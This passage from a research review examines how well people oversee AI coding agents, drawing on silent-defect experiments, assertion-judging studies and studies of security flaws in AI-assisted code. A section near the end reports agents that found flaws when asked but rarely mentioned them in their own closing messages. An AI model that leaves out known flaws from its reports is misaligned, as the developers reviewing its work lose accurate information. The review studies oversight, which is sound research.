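One participant did nothing on the final task, which left 71 silent defects to catch. Participants fixed 28 of them (39%).

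### Where the checks fell short

Participants had done some checking in most of the cases where they missed the defect. In 65 of the 71 cases, they did something beyond running the required checks. In 40 cases they examined a risk that the requirements raised, and in 35 of those they produced evidence that exposed the defect. They recognized the defect in 30 cases and fixed it in 26. They fixed two more defects without a targeted test, at least one of them by reading the code.

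The other 43 cases ended like this:

| Where the attempt ended | Cases |
|---|---|
| No check beyond the required ones | 6 |
| Only a generic check, such as rerunning the supplied example | 23 |
| A check for some other risk in the requirements | 5 |
| A check that exposed the defect, but the participant didn't recognize it | 5 |
| The participant recognized the defect but didn't manage to fix it | 4 |

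The task about members' charges, whose defective code ignored refunds as if they were cancelled charges, shows why a generic check achieves so little. Suppose a member has one approved charge of $40. The function correctly returns $40, and it still does when a cancelled charge of $15 is added. Testing a cancelled charge is sensible, because a programmer could easily get cancellations wrong, but it doesn't reveal the defect. The function gives a wrong answer only when someone tests a refund. A $40 refund should bring the total to zero, but the function still returns $40.

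Unlike the flaw in the file function, this one could be found without outside knowledge, because the task description listed all the requirements. The people who made only generic checks had access to the relevant sentence but didn't test the code against it. The recordings don't show whether this was due to a lack of skill or a lack of effort.

Some participants left the checking to the agent. One copied in the instructions and asked it to handle edge cases, and another asked it to write tests and then ran them. This helps only if the agent's tests don't repeat its mistake. *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026) examined 249 pieces of incorrect engineering simulation code that agents had checked themselves before submitting. In 71 of them (28.5%), the code and the calculations used to check it shared an error or an untested assumption. The sample excludes correct code, so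 28.5% isn't the rate at which such checks fail, but the result shows that an agent's own tests can be weak evidence that its code is correct.

Generic checks are also common outside the laboratory. *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (2026) surveyed scientists who program with AI. 53% described running the code to see whether it produced errors, 19% described reading it, and 3% mentioned a set of tests.

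Reading code can reveal defects that running it doesn't. *Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (2026) collected people's accounts of flaws in code that had worked when demonstrated, including a fix that silently turned off input validation. Only people who had set aside time to read the code caught these flaws. However, such accounts can't include flaws that nobody found.

The counts in the table involve some judgment. In Dissanayake and colleagues' study, one researcher classified the participants' messages and test code. A second researcher independently classified about a quarter of them and agreed with the first 75% of the time, so a few cases could belong in a neighboring row. The total of 28 fixed defects doesn't depend on this classification.

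### Harder defects and better programmers

The overall rate of 39% hides large differences between tasks.

| Task | Silent defect | Fixed | Mean confidence (out of 5) | Mean time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merge overlapping class times | Also merges classes that are back to back | 1 of 12 | 4.08 | 8.7 min |
| List who attended each class | Drops members from any class after their first | 3 of 12 | 4.08 | 7.3 min |
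| Report each machine's current status | Keeps the first reading instead of the latest | 4 of 12 | 4.00 | 7.9 min |
| Put a waiting list in order | Keeps a member's first listed request instead of the earliest | 5 of 11 | 4.27 | 6.4 min |
| Merge duplicate class tags | Separates "HIIT" from "hiit" again when sorting | 6 of 12 | 3.83 | 10.1 min |
| Add up members' charges | Ignores refunds | 9 of 12 | 4.50 | 6.1 min |

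With about a dozen people per task, each rate is rough, but the gap between 1 and 9 is too wide to be chance. Effort doesn't explain it either, since participants spent longer on the class times than on the charges and caught far fewer defects. The class times didn't need special knowledge, because everyone understands that one class can end at ten and another start at ten. But participants had to think of that case, and even then they might see nothing odd in a single merged slot from nine to eleven. A missing refund is harder to overlook because it leaves the wrong amount of money.

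A different choice of six defects could easily have produced an overall rate of 20% or 60%, so a manager can't use the 39% to estimate what share of an agent's real flaws their developers catch.

Participants who called themselves beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39%, and advanced programmers 57%. This fits the view that reviewers miss defects because they lack knowledge, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers, and even the advanced ones missed more than two defects in five. The less experienced participants were not correspondingly less confident. One said they had understood the expected output but not all of the code, and had accepted the code and run the test cases.

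People who delegate to AI agents most often caught silent defects about as well as everyone else. If a long run of apparent successes makes people careless, they should have done worse, because they have had the most successes. But a moderate effect could go undetected in a sample of 36, and frequent users may also have learned where agents go wrong, which would counteract any carelessness.

### After the feedback

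Participants fixed 10 of 36 silent defects in the first round and 18 of 35 in the second, after seeing their results. They did some extra checking about as often in both rounds (about 92% of cases in the first and 91% in the second), but their checks and their interpretation of the results improved.

| Silent defects in which participants... | First round (36) | Second round (35) |
|---|---|---|
| made an extra check | 33 | 32 |
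| checked a relevant risk | 18 | 22 |
| produced evidence of the defect | 15 | 20 |
| recognized the defect | 11 | 19 |
| fixed it, by any route | 10 | 18 |

Only the improvements in recognizing and fixing defects were statistically significant. Participants who had the evidence on their screens failed to recognize it four times out of 15 in the first round and once out of 20 in the second.

The participants can't have become much better programmers between two rounds of an experiment, so they must have had some ability in the first round that they weren't using. The same was true of the people in the flight simulator who caught twice as many failures after ten minutes of manual monitoring. This unused ability counts against a strict version of the view that reviewers lack knowledge. It also supports the central claim of the view that hidden errors make complacency worse, which is that people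 would check better if they learned about the errors they had missed.

The support is limited because every participant got the feedback. A group that did the second round without it might also have improved, from practice with the interface and this kind of task. Some of what participants learned was also about the experiment itself. One said that failing a task they had felt good about suggested "there might be a trap in the questions". A developer who learns of a defect nine months after accepting it gets much weaker feedback, about one function among hundreds. Even right after the feedback, participants failed to fix 17 of 35 defects.

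### After a visible failure

Participants caught silent defects about equally often before the round's visible failure (39%) and after it (40%). A difference appeared only among the later defects, where participants caught 12 of 24 that came immediately after the failure but 1 of 11 that came after an intervening correct task.

Most of the contrast comes from an unusually low catch rate in one group of six people, who all had the tasks in the same order. A few weak programmers among them would be enough to produce it. The results don't quite fit the explanation that the failure made people more alert and one success made them relax again. If alertness had simply worn off, the catch rate should have returned to its ordinary level, and the best available estimate of that level is the 39% for defects that came before the failure. Instead it was one in 11, or 9%. The rise from 39% to 50% straight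 after a failure is small enough to be chance.

Dissanayake and colleagues adjusted for how hard each task was, and the difference remained. Their main test gave a p-value of 0.046, just under the usual 0.05 threshold, and they call the evidence suggestive rather than conclusive. The counts are also off by one, since 12 and 1 make 13 of 35, or 37%, while 40% would need 14. If the missing case belongs to the small group, that group's rate doubles. The 39% is also an imperfect baseline, because half of those defects came in the second round, after everyone had seen a visible failure in the first.

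Older laboratory studies of the first-failure effect were just as mixed. The lack of an overall difference is some evidence against the view that hidden errors make complacency worse, since that view relies on visible failures to restore people's caution. Visible failures could still have a brief effect, but it wouldn't matter much at a company whose agent visibly fails once in 50 tasks.

### Confidence in work that was wrong

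Participants who missed a silent defect usually thought they had succeeded. In 34 of the 43 misses (79%), the participant rated their confidence 4 or 5 out of 5. Average confidence was almost the same whether or not the participant had fixed the defect, and the feedback between rounds didn't noticeably change that.

People had some reason to be confident overall. Assuming nobody broke a correct function, about 70% of the solutions that had passed the checks from the start were right in the end. But people's confidence didn't help them tell which solutions were right.

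This bears on the view that checking less is a sensible use of time. Some participants clearly did save time this way. One said that the tasks "felt low stakes" and didn't seem to deserve more effort, which is hard to fault under the cost rule because a missed defect in an experiment harms nobody. But someone who knowingly saves time on a check should also know that a risk remains, and a rating of 5 out of 5 doesn't suggest much awareness of that risk.

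Participants' ratings of their own thoroughness complicate this. Sixteen participants fixed one silent defect and missed the other, and on average they rated their checking almost a full point higher, on the five-point scale, for the task where they had fixed the defect. Finding a defect may itself make people feel thorough, but longer work and more test runs also went with higher ratings. It seems that people could tell when they had checked less than usual but didn't think they had missed anything as a result. In the cost rule's terms, they had underestimated p, the chance of a hidden flaw. In this experiment p was very high, because half of the agent's functions that initially passed the checks were defective.

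Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Some of the difference was time spent on repairs, so the extra checking took less than five minutes. When half the functions have a defect, checking each one for five more minutes would take ten minutes per defect found if the extra checking always worked, and 20 if it worked half the time. That would be worth the time for most real software. With an agent that leaves a defect in one function in 50, the same checking would take more than four hours per defect found, even if it always worked.

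People who skim an agent's work can sometimes reasonably expect to catch defects later, but participants in the experiment had no later stage at which to do so. In *Waypoint*, Felder, Cena and Chen (2026) interviewed ten software practitioners about the plans that coding agents write before they start. Five had accepted plans they didn't fully understand, often because they could undo the result or expected to inspect the code later. One spent less than five minutes on a plan and then went through the code line by line. Another skipped part of a plan and later estimated that reading it would have saved half an hour.

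### How many misses the agent caused

Dissanayake and colleagues designed their experiment to see how oversight breaks down. It works well for that, but it can't show how much of the breakdown is complacency, because all participants had agents that went wrong equally often and none had other work to do. An experiment on complacency needs a comparison, for example between people whose agents have good and poor records, or between people with and without a second task.

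The study also had no group that reviewed the same functions as a colleague's work or wrote them unaided, so the 39% has no comparison figure like those in the flight simulator studies. In the mammogram experiment, about two thirds of the misses would probably have happened without the software, but the equivalent share here is unknown. A good programmer who wrote the class-times function alone might well have made the same mistake about back-to-back classes.

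The agent visibly failed on every third task, participants had no competing work, the instructions warned them about the checks, and nobody had time to see a long run of successes with this agent. Under the integrated model, these conditions should make people about as alert as they ever are with an automated system, yet participants still missed 61% of the silent defects. Either they brought complacency with them from the agents they use every day, or many of the misses have another cause. The lack of any link with experience is weak evidence against the first explanation. Busier developers using a better agent might miss even more, but this study didn't test that.

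### Reviewing the agent's assertions

Some researchers hope people can review something shorter instead of reading all of an agent's code. One candidate is the assertion, a line of code that raises an error if a result doesn't meet a stated condition. If a developer can confirm that the assertions are right, the computer can check the code's results against them.

*Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (Kaufman, Murali and colleagues, 2026) reports a study of 86 Python programmers, about two thirds of them professionals. Each saw a series of short functions, along with an assertion written by a language model and a description of the function. They were told to assume each function was correct and decide whether the assertion described it properly. They judged 74% of the correct assertions rightly but only 49% of the incorrect ones, and were about equally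 confident in both cases, at roughly 4 out of 5.

The participants accepted 74% of the correct assertions and 51% of the incorrect ones, so they could tell the difference to some degree and leaned toward accepting. They rejected 49% of the incorrect assertions, about the same share as random guessing would.

In one example, the function returns the numbers that two lists have in common, each listed once. For the lists [1, 1, 2] and [1, 4], the answer is a single 1. The faulty assertion includes the repeated 1 from the first list, so it rejects the right answer. Only 10% of those who saw it noticed that it was wrong, while 92% of those who saw the correct version approved it. For a function about matching parentheses, 82% recognized the faulty assertion as wrong, but only 18% approved the correct one. A general habit of saying yes can't explain both results; some assertions look right or wrong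 regardless of whether they are correct.

People who wrongly accepted a faulty assertion took 97 seconds on average, and people who caught one took 123. Ten other programmers thought aloud as they worked, and their remarks suggest a reason. When they judged an assertion to be wrong, they had often worked through an example that would break it, but mostly to confirm a suspicion they already had. If people look for a counterexample only when something seems off, they won't look for one when a defect is silent, because the code seems fine. The 23 generic checks in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment could have the same cause.

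Kaufman and colleagues also added a plain-language comment explaining each assertion. Comments didn't improve accuracy, even when they were exactly right. With incomplete comments, people were more confident than with no comments, and less accurate than with exact ones. A coding agent's smooth summary of its work may have a similar effect.

Years of programming, skill in Python and practice in writing assertions did not predict who judged well in Kaufman and colleagues' study, although skill was associated with better detection in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment. The tasks may explain the difference. A skilled programmer can find out what a function does by writing a good test for it, but Kaufman and colleagues' participants mostly had to reason about a dense line of logic on the page.

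The experiment did not include human-written assertions for comparison, so participants' tendency to accept assertions may have nothing to do with AI. The researchers suggest that it may just be harder to see that a logical statement is wrong than to see that it is right. The assertions also came from older GPT models. Better models make fewer mistakes, but there is no reason to think the remaining ones are easier to spot.

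### The strain of checking

If checking is tiring, people may do less of it as the day goes on, whatever they think of the agent. *When Help Hurts* (2026), a conference paper by Fan, Liu and colleagues, describes a study with 60 participants and three Python tasks, according to CHI 2026 map's review. The researchers compared working without AI to using the same model through suggestions in the code, a chat window or a structured form of prompting. The assistant reduced workload, saved time and improved correctness, but stress and fatigue rose over the session. A measure the researchers call verification load partly accounted for the rise.

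Verification load was calculated from traces of people's work: failed runs, the time until the code first compiled, the amount of rewriting, pauses, and switches between activities. Somebody carefully checking an assistant's code would score high, but so would somebody struggling to get bad code to run. The link between verification load and fatigue is also a correlation within one session, on three short tasks.

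The finding supports the view that checking less is sensible, in that c, the time and effort a check takes, can grow during the day even when the number of minutes stays the same. It also offers an alternative to the view that hidden errors make complacency worse, since a reviewer who gets sloppy late in the afternoon may be tired rather than too trusting. Dissanayake and colleagues' participants improved between the first round and the second, so if they were getting tired, the feedback and practice outweighed the fatigue. Their results also suggest that pauses are a good sign in a reviewer. Participants spent 62% of their time not typing when they fixed a silent defect, compared with 43% when they missed one.

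*Feeling Easier, Working Harder* (2026) found that AI help increased workload when people had to understand existing code, regardless of the code's length or their experience. It attributes the increase to the added task of comparing the AI's statements with their own understanding while they were still forming it. Fan and colleagues' experiment found a lower workload with AI, but an assistant that writes code saves more work than one that explains it. Reviewing an agent's work is closer to the second case, so developers who review code with an AI's help may already face the kind of competing task that laboratory researchers had to add to their experiments.

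People can avoid much of this strain by accepting code quickly and relying on tests to find mistakes. In *To Tab or Not to Tab*, Hutchison, Patel and colleagues (2026) observed 55 first-year programming students doing this. Their tool suggested one line of code at a time, and occasionally the line was deliberately wrong, such as one that lowered a counter instead of raising it. Students who accepted more suggestions also accepted more of the wrong ones, with a correlation of 0.73. Part of this correlation is to be expected, since anyone who accepts nearly every suggestion will accept nearly every mistake. Students who ran their code more often were, if anything, more likely to have accepted wrong lines.

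Yet accepting wrong lines was only weakly related to how well students did on the task. They could see which of the 26 tests their program passed, so they had a good chance of noticing a mistake a few minutes later and fixing it. For errors of that kind, accepting first and testing afterward is reasonable. But someone who worked the same way on Dissanayake and colleagues' tasks would have handed in every silent defect, because those defects all passed the checks.

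## Whether AI-assisted code contains more security flaws its authors miss

Dissanayake and colleagues had no unaided comparison group, but some studies of security flaws have included one. In these studies, researchers set programming tasks that contain a known trap, let some people use an AI assistant, and count the flaws in each group's code. The results conflict, and the best-known experiment used a model that is now about four years old.

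### Five tasks with and without Codex

Perry and colleagues, whose experiment supplied the "/safedir" task, gave 33 of their 47 participants an assistant built on a 2022 version of Codex. The other 14 worked without AI, and everyone could search the web. About two thirds of the participants were undergraduates. The researchers told participants at the start that the problems were security-related, gave them up to two hours, and graded each solution by hand. They set six tasks but left one out of the analysis because its wording was too vague.

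| Task | Secure, with AI | Secure, without | Insecure, with AI | Insecure, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encrypt and decrypt a message (Python) | 21% | 43% | 52% | 14% |
| Sign a message (Python) | 3% | 21% | 0% | 0% |
| Open files in one folder only (Python) | 12% | 29% | 73% | 50% |
| Add a row to a database (JavaScript) | 36% | 50% | 36% | 7% or 21% |
| Write a number with commas (C) | 21% | 14% | 33% | 43% |

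The remaining solutions were partly secure or impossible to grade.

People with the assistant did worse on four of the five tasks. They gave significantly more insecure solutions to the encryption task and significantly fewer secure ones to the signing task. The database result is less certain because the paper is inconsistent about how many unaided people wrote code open to SQL injection. The figure is 7% in the text, which would be one person, but the results table implies 21%, or three people. The reported p-value of 0.041 fits one person. With three, it would be about 0.3, and the difference could easily be due to chance.

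The researchers also ran a regression that adjusted for years of programming, student status and whether people had taken a security class. Across all five tasks, having the assistant was associated with 47% lower odds of a secure solution (p = 0.056), and never having taken a security class was associated with 48% lower odds (p = 0.049). For individual tasks, the assistant's effect was not statistically significant after the researchers corrected for multiple tests. The abstract's claim that people with AI wrote "significantly less secure code" is therefore a little stronger than the regression supports.

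### The folder check in Python

The check that the assistant often produced for the folder task amounts to two lines:

```python
if path.startswith("/safedir"):
    return open(path)
```

A path containing two dots or a symbolic link gets past this check. A more careful programmer might call `os.path.abspath(path)` first, which resolves the dots but not the links. Perry and colleagues graded solutions that stopped only the dots or only the links as partly secure. `os.path.realpath(path)` resolves both. Even then, the comparison should be with "/safedir/", including the final slash, because "/safedir-old/passwords" also begins with "/safedir".

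Ordinary tests can't distinguish these versions. People with the assistant were significantly more likely to get the links wrong. The overall gap of 12% against 29% is less certain because it comes from 4 of 33 people and 4 of 14. A rough 95% interval for the difference runs from 10 points in the assistant's favor to 43 points against it.

Perry and colleagues suggest that people with the assistant may have searched the web less, and so missed the pages where others learned about resolving the path. If so, the assistant did harm without making anyone less careful, because it replaced searches in which people sometimes came across what they needed to know.

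### What the authors believed about their code

On every task, people with the assistant were on average more confident that their solution was secure. Among those whose encryption code was insecure, the average confidence rating was 3.5 with the assistant and 2.0 without it.

Among participants with the assistant, those who solved a task securely had less trust in it to write secure code. On the folder task, their trust averaged 1.5, compared with 4.0 for those whose solutions were insecure. On the signing task, the averages were 1.0 and 3.5. This is weak evidence that trust led people to check less and miss more flaws, because only four people with the assistant solved the folder task securely and only one solved the signing task securely. Participants also gave these ratings afterward, and someone who has just repaired the assistant's code has good reason to trust it less, so the outcome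 may have caused the rating.

The researchers also recorded how often people copied the assistant's output. On the database task, people without security experience copied 25% of the outputs they received, compared with 7% for people with security experience. On the folder task, both groups copied about 5%. Of the secure solutions, 87% differed substantially from anything the assistant had written, which suggests that people had to rework its code to make it safe.

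One participant on the signing task received code that worked but was insecure. They added a missing import, wrote some tests, saw them pass and submitted the code. The participant made an effort to check the code, but only for correct output.

### Later studies with different results

In the largest of these experiments, developers who used AI wrote more secure code on average, but the overall difference between the groups wasn't significant (p = 0.077). For *The Impact of AI-Assisted Development on Software Security*, Jost, Horstmann and colleagues (2026) recruited 159 developers through a freelancing site and divided them equally between no AI, the free version of Google's Gemini and the paid version. The developers were asked to write part of a small web application where users register, log in and manage a list of links, and were all told to pay attention to security. Each working solution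 got a point for each of five common vulnerabilities it avoided. The average scores were 1.81 without AI, 2.07 with free Gemini and 2.26 with paid Gemini.

All three groups gave their work an average security rating between 5.2 and 5.5 on a seven-point scale, although the typical solution had three of the five vulnerabilities. The developers without AI were nearly as overconfident as the others.

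Mousavi, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage*, tested 44 professional developers on two Java tasks: opening an encrypted connection to a server and getting a user's permission to read their Gmail account. Each developer did one task with GitHub Copilot, running on GPT-4o, and the other without AI. They had been told that their work would be judged on both function and security.

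Nobody produced a fully secure solution to either task. On the connection task, all 44 participants left out the check that a server's certificate, its proof of identity, belongs to the server the program was supposed to reach. An attacker with a valid certificate for another site could then intercept the traffic while the connection appeared to work normally. Most participants failed to recognize that their solution was insecure, with or without Copilot. They acknowledged it in 8 of 44 cases without Copilot and 3 of 44 with it, a difference that wasn't significant either.

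Jost and colleagues and Mousavi and colleagues both summarize two earlier studies that used only the C language. In *Lost at C*, Sandoval, Pearce and colleagues (2023) had 58 students program a shopping list, some with a Codex model. The students with AI introduced security bugs at a rate at most about 10% higher than those without it. In *A User-centered Security Evaluation of Copilot*, Asare, Nagappan and Asokan (2024) gave 25 students and professionals a sign-in task and a transaction task. Using Copilot was associated with more secure solutions to the harder problem but made no difference on the easier one. Oh and colleagues studied deliberately poisoned tools and found that professionals who used one were more likely to write insecure code.

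| Study | People | Assistant | Task | Comparison | Security result | Beliefs about security |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perry and colleagues | 47, mostly students | Codex (2022) | Five short tasks in three languages | 33 with AI, 14 without | Worse with AI on four tasks; pooled p = 0.056 | Measured; higher with AI |
| Sandoval and colleagues | 58 students | Codex | Shopping list in C | With and without AI | Bug rate at most about 10% higher with AI | – |
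| Asare and colleagues | 25 students and professionals | Copilot | Sign-in and transaction in C | With and without AI | Better with AI on the harder problem only | – |
| Jost and colleagues | 159 developers | Gemini, free and paid | Web application in Python | Three groups of 53 | No significant difference | Measured; similar in all groups |
| Mousavi and colleagues | 44 professionals | Copilot (GPT-4o) | Two security tasks in Java | Each person did one task with AI and one without | Nobody fully secure; no significant difference | Measured; most didn't recognize the flaws |

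The dashes mark the two studies for which neither summary mentions a measure of beliefs.

### Why the results disagree

Better models are not a complete explanation, because Sandoval and colleagues used a weaker Codex model than Perry and colleagues did and still found little harm.

The tasks probably matter more. Perry and colleagues found no clear harm on their one C task, and C was the only language in the two earlier studies. In the web application that Jost and colleagues set, the effect of AI depended on the vulnerability. Without AI, 40% of solutions stored passwords unsafely, compared with about 19% with Gemini, and the share open to SQL injection fell from 21% to about 10%. But more than 90% of solutions lacked protection against forged requests with or without AI, and the results for checking users' input also hardly differed. The same experiment would have shown a large benefit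 if it had tested only password storage, and none if it had tested only input checks.

Participants' skill differed too. Jost and colleagues found that more experienced programmers wrote safer code. Their results table implies that each additional five years or so raised the odds of avoiding a vulnerability by 23%, though one passage in the paper puts the increase at 43%. Developers who reported security experience did no better than those who reported none; they scored slightly lower (1.95 against 2.20), a difference that could be chance. This counts against the view that reviewers mainly lack knowledge, but "security experience" there could mean a single course.

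The studies also differed in which code they scored. Jost and colleagues left out solutions that didn't work, and Mousavi and colleagues kept only those that worked or nearly did. On the Gmail task, 20 of 22 people succeeded with Copilot and only 10 of 22 without it. Those who succeeded without it were probably better programmers than average, so comparing only working solutions gives the unaided group an advantage. Scoring every solution has its own problem, because a program that never reaches the database can't be open to SQL injection.

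Egli and Balebako (2026), in *How to Compare the Security of Code Written by Humans to LLM-generated Code*, argue that many contradictions in this field come from testing people and models under unequal conditions. They want researchers to give both the same instructions and run both sets of code in the same environment. One comparison they criticize used over 500,000 code samples, but the models worked from descriptions extracted from the finished human code, so they arguably had a different task from the human programmers. In another, one person wrote all the human solutions.

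Small samples explain some of the rest, and a result that isn't significant doesn't show that two groups are equal. Jost and colleagues chose their sample size to detect a medium-sized effect, so they could easily have missed a small one. Based on their published averages, a rough 95% interval for the benefit of paid Gemini runs from zero to 0.9 points out of five, and the interval for free Gemini runs from a loss of 0.15 points to a gain of 0.67. These intervals are consistent with a useful benefit but not with a large harm. The pooled estimate from Perry and colleagues is in the opposite direction, with an interval from 72% lower odds of a secure solution to almost no difference. So the two experiments got different results, and the later one didn't merely fail to detect what the earlier one had found.

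### How often current agents write insecure code

None of these user studies tested a current coding agent. Measurements of current agents come from benchmarks, in which the agent works alone and nobody reviews the result.

Wu and colleagues published enough detail about their benchmark results for readers to calculate how much of four agents' working code was unsafe. For GPT-5.6-Sol, Qwen3.8-Max, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, between 72% and 76% of the solutions that passed the functional tests failed a security test. The impact statement of *Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (2025) gives a similar figure, over 70%, for an older set of agents. The two sets of tasks differ too much for the similar figures to show that agents haven't improved.

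The rate also depends on what the user asks for. When Wu and colleagues added one sentence asking for secure code, the share of tasks on which GPT-5.6-Sol wrote code that was both working and secure rose from 24.7% to 46.2%. The six agents did best on memory safety, where the necessary checks sit next to the code they protect. They did worst when security depended on an unwritten policy, such as which data a response may reveal, and succeeded on only 0.7% of those tasks. Reviewers also tend to miss violations of unwritten rules, as they did with the negative number of vacation days, so agents seem to leave many of the flaws that people are least likely to notice.

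These percentages don't show that agents write worse code than people. Wu and colleagues built their tasks from real software whose original code contained the vulnerability, so by the same standard the original developers had failed every task. Mousavi and colleagues describe an earlier study that used the same idea, in which Asare and colleagues gave Copilot the beginnings of programs where people had introduced vulnerabilities. Copilot reproduced the flaw about a third of the time. But selecting cases where people failed makes almost any other programmer look good. A fair comparison would need new tasks that neither people nor agents had already got wrong.

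Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*, found that the security of agents' code depends heavily on the code around it. They removed a piece of code from real C and C++ projects and asked agents to write it again. Each project had two versions, one where similar code elsewhere contained the necessary safety check and one where it didn't. GPT-5.6 Sol's code withstood a known attack 91% of the time in the first version and 42% in the second. Across five agents, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, the average gap was 35 percentage points.

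The researchers then took code with the flaw and asked three of the agents that had written it whether it contained any bugs. The agents identified the flaw about 70% of the time. GPT-6 Astra found it in 76% of cases when asked, but hadn't mentioned it in any of its original closing messages. Claude Opus 5.5 had mentioned it in only 12% of its own. A developer who read those messages would usually have had no warning of a flaw that the agent could have pointed out. However, the researchers asked only about flawed code, so they didn't measure how often the same question would produce false alarms.

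If agents copy insecure code, one flaw that a developer accepts can lead to several more. L in the cost rule should therefore include the loss from those copies. Sun and colleagues tested only one round of changes, so nobody knows how quickly the copies would accumulate.

Repeated revision by an AI may also add flaws. In *Security Degradation in Iterative AI Code Generation*, Shukla, Joshi and Syed (2025) had GPT-4o make ten successive revisions to each of ten secure programs, with no human involved. The average number of vulnerabilities per program rose from 2.1 in the first round to 6.2 in the last three. GPT-4o is old, but if current agents behave similarly, a careful review of the first version gives little assurance that the tenth is secure.

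### Agent-written changes in real projects

Fu and colleagues looked for flaws in real projects instead of benchmark tasks. They found security weaknesses in about 30% of the pieces of AI-generated code they examined from the code-sharing site GitHub, according to the summary by Mousavi and colleagues.

In *Debt Behind the AI Boom*, Liu, Widyasari and colleagues (2026) collected 302,600 changes explicitly marked as AI-written from more than 6,000 public projects, and ran automatic checkers on the code before and after each change. The checkers found at least one new problem in 7.5% to 14.8% of the changes, depending on the assistant. These rates are far below the benchmark rates, but the two aren't comparable, because automatic checkers recognize familiar patterns and would miss many flaws that an attack would expose. Of the problems they did find, 89.3% were "code smells", which make code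 harder to maintain, rather than security flaws.

Liu and colleagues also checked whether each problem was still in the latest version of the project, and 22.7% were. Some of the others may have disappeared without anyone noticing them, because a developer can also remove a problem by deleting the file or rewriting the function for another reason. In one case, Copilot wrote a system command that could let an attacker add their own commands, and a later change removed the flaw with a note about improving security. In another, Copilot used a constant it had never defined, which caused a runtime error. That flaw was visible to anyone who ran the code, yet it stayed in the project for over three weeks.

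In *Trust but Verify?*, a 2026 conference poster, Sakib, Banik and Jadliwala examined 4,022 agent-proposed changes that touched sensitive files, such as configuration files and scripts. Language models acting as judges flagged a possible security problem in 38.9% of them, mostly minor lapses such as installing software without specifying an exact version. The researchers also found 74 real passwords or keys exposed in the code, and people had introduced about two thirds of them. Only 14 of the 74 drew a comment or an automatic report. The researchers count the other 60 as failures of review, but their chart labels them "silently removed", so it is unclear how many went unnoticed.

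### What finished code reveals about checking

Researchers who score finished code see the combined result of two things, how many flaws went into the draft and how many the author took out. If a draft contains g flaws and the author removes a share d of them, then

flaws in the finished code = g × (1 − d)

Suppose unaided programmers put three flaws into their drafts and remove one. With a poor assistant, the drafts contain six flaws and the programmers remove four. With a good assistant, the drafts contain two flaws and nobody checks the code. The finished code contains two flaws in all three cases, so an experimenter would report no difference, even though the second group removed twice the share of flaws that the first did and the third didn't check at all.

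So the null results from Jost and colleagues and from Mousavi and colleagues are compatible with a good deal of complacency. The worse code that Perry and colleagues found could have occurred without any complacency, because Codex may have introduced more flaws than people knew how to recognize. Perry and colleagues traced the source of each mistake in the finished code, and the assistant contributed to at least as many as the participants did. To measure d, they would also have needed to count the assistant's flaws that participants noticed and fixed.

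All 44 developers left out the certificate check, half of them with Copilot and half without. Misplaced trust in an assistant can't explain why the unaided half missed it. They more likely didn't know about the check. Because everyone left it out, the task couldn't have revealed any effect of Copilot on this flaw, good or bad.

Some of the researchers recorded behavior related to checking. Perry and colleagues counted copied answers, but someone who reads an answer carefully and finds nothing wrong will copy it too. Mousavi and colleagues recorded people's screens and analyzed their prompts. Only two of the 44 participants deliberately raised security with Copilot. One of them asked it to review the finished Gmail code, received advice about storing credentials safely, and ended the task without acting on it. In the study by Jost and colleagues, 41 people said they trusted Gemini's suggestions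 because they could judge them from their own knowledge or look them up. The researchers saw only the submitted code, so they couldn't tell whether people had done either. Bappy and colleagues similarly criticize technical evaluations because they measure the code but provide little information about how people arrived at it.

None of the five user studies in the table varied the assistant's reliability to see whether people checked a more reliable one less. The closest is a comparison of the free and paid versions of Gemini. Developers trusted the two about equally to write secure code (4.2 and 4.1 on a seven-point scale), and the finished code was similar too, so the comparison can't show what happens when people know that one tool is much better than another.

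Perry and colleagues also didn't track any participant's flaw through to its discovery. They told participants at the end that they would examine the solutions for security mistakes, but they didn't set a second round of tasks to test whether people who learned of their own mistakes would check the assistant more closely.

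## Whether reliability and late discovery change how closely people check agents

Testing whether people check a better AI less closely requires giving different people AI of different quality and recording what they do. None of the programming studies did this, but a hiring experiment did. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua paid 181 professional recruiters to judge 44 job applications each and randomly assigned the quality of each recruiter's AI.

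### Recruiters with better and worse AI

The recruiters had to decide whom to interview for a software job, based only on mathematical ability. Dell'Acqua built the applications from an international survey of adults that included a mathematics test, so every decision had a right answer. Some recruiters had no AI. The others had an AI that was right about 75%, 85% or more than 99% of the time, and they knew how accurate theirs was. Recruiters learned whether each decision was correct for the first 12 applications, but got no feedback on the other 32, which were used for the results.

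| Recruiter's AI | Followed its advice | Right decisions | Time per application |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 72% | 20 seconds |
| Right 75% of the time | 53% | 75% | 30 seconds |
| Right 85% of the time | 74% | 74% | 19 seconds |
| Almost always right | 85% | 85% | 19 seconds |

The figures are approximate, because they come from regressions that adjust for the recruiters' characteristics.

Recruiters spent less time on each application with the 85% AI than with the 75% one, but about as long as recruiters with no AI, so the worse AI made people slow down. Recruiters also had to click to open each part of an application, and the number of clicks hardly differed between groups. "Asleep" is therefore a strong word for the recruiters with the better AI, although, as in the Berlin experiments, they may not have taken in what they opened.

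The evidence on accuracy is weaker. The one-point gap in correct decisions between the two imperfect AIs could easily be chance (p = 0.52). Dell'Acqua's claim that the worse AI led to better judgments depends on a ten-point score that also counts how confident each recruiter was. Recruiters with the worse AI scored about 0.2 points higher on it, with a p-value of 0.06 or 0.05 depending on the adjustments.

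The published rates are also hard to reconcile. For recruiters to agree with the 75%-accurate AI only 53% of the time and still be right 75% of the time, they would have to reject about 95% of its wrong recommendations. That seems unlikely, since recruiters without AI got more than a quarter of the applications wrong. For the 85%-accurate AI, the same calculation gives a more believable result, with recruiters rejecting about half of its wrong recommendations.

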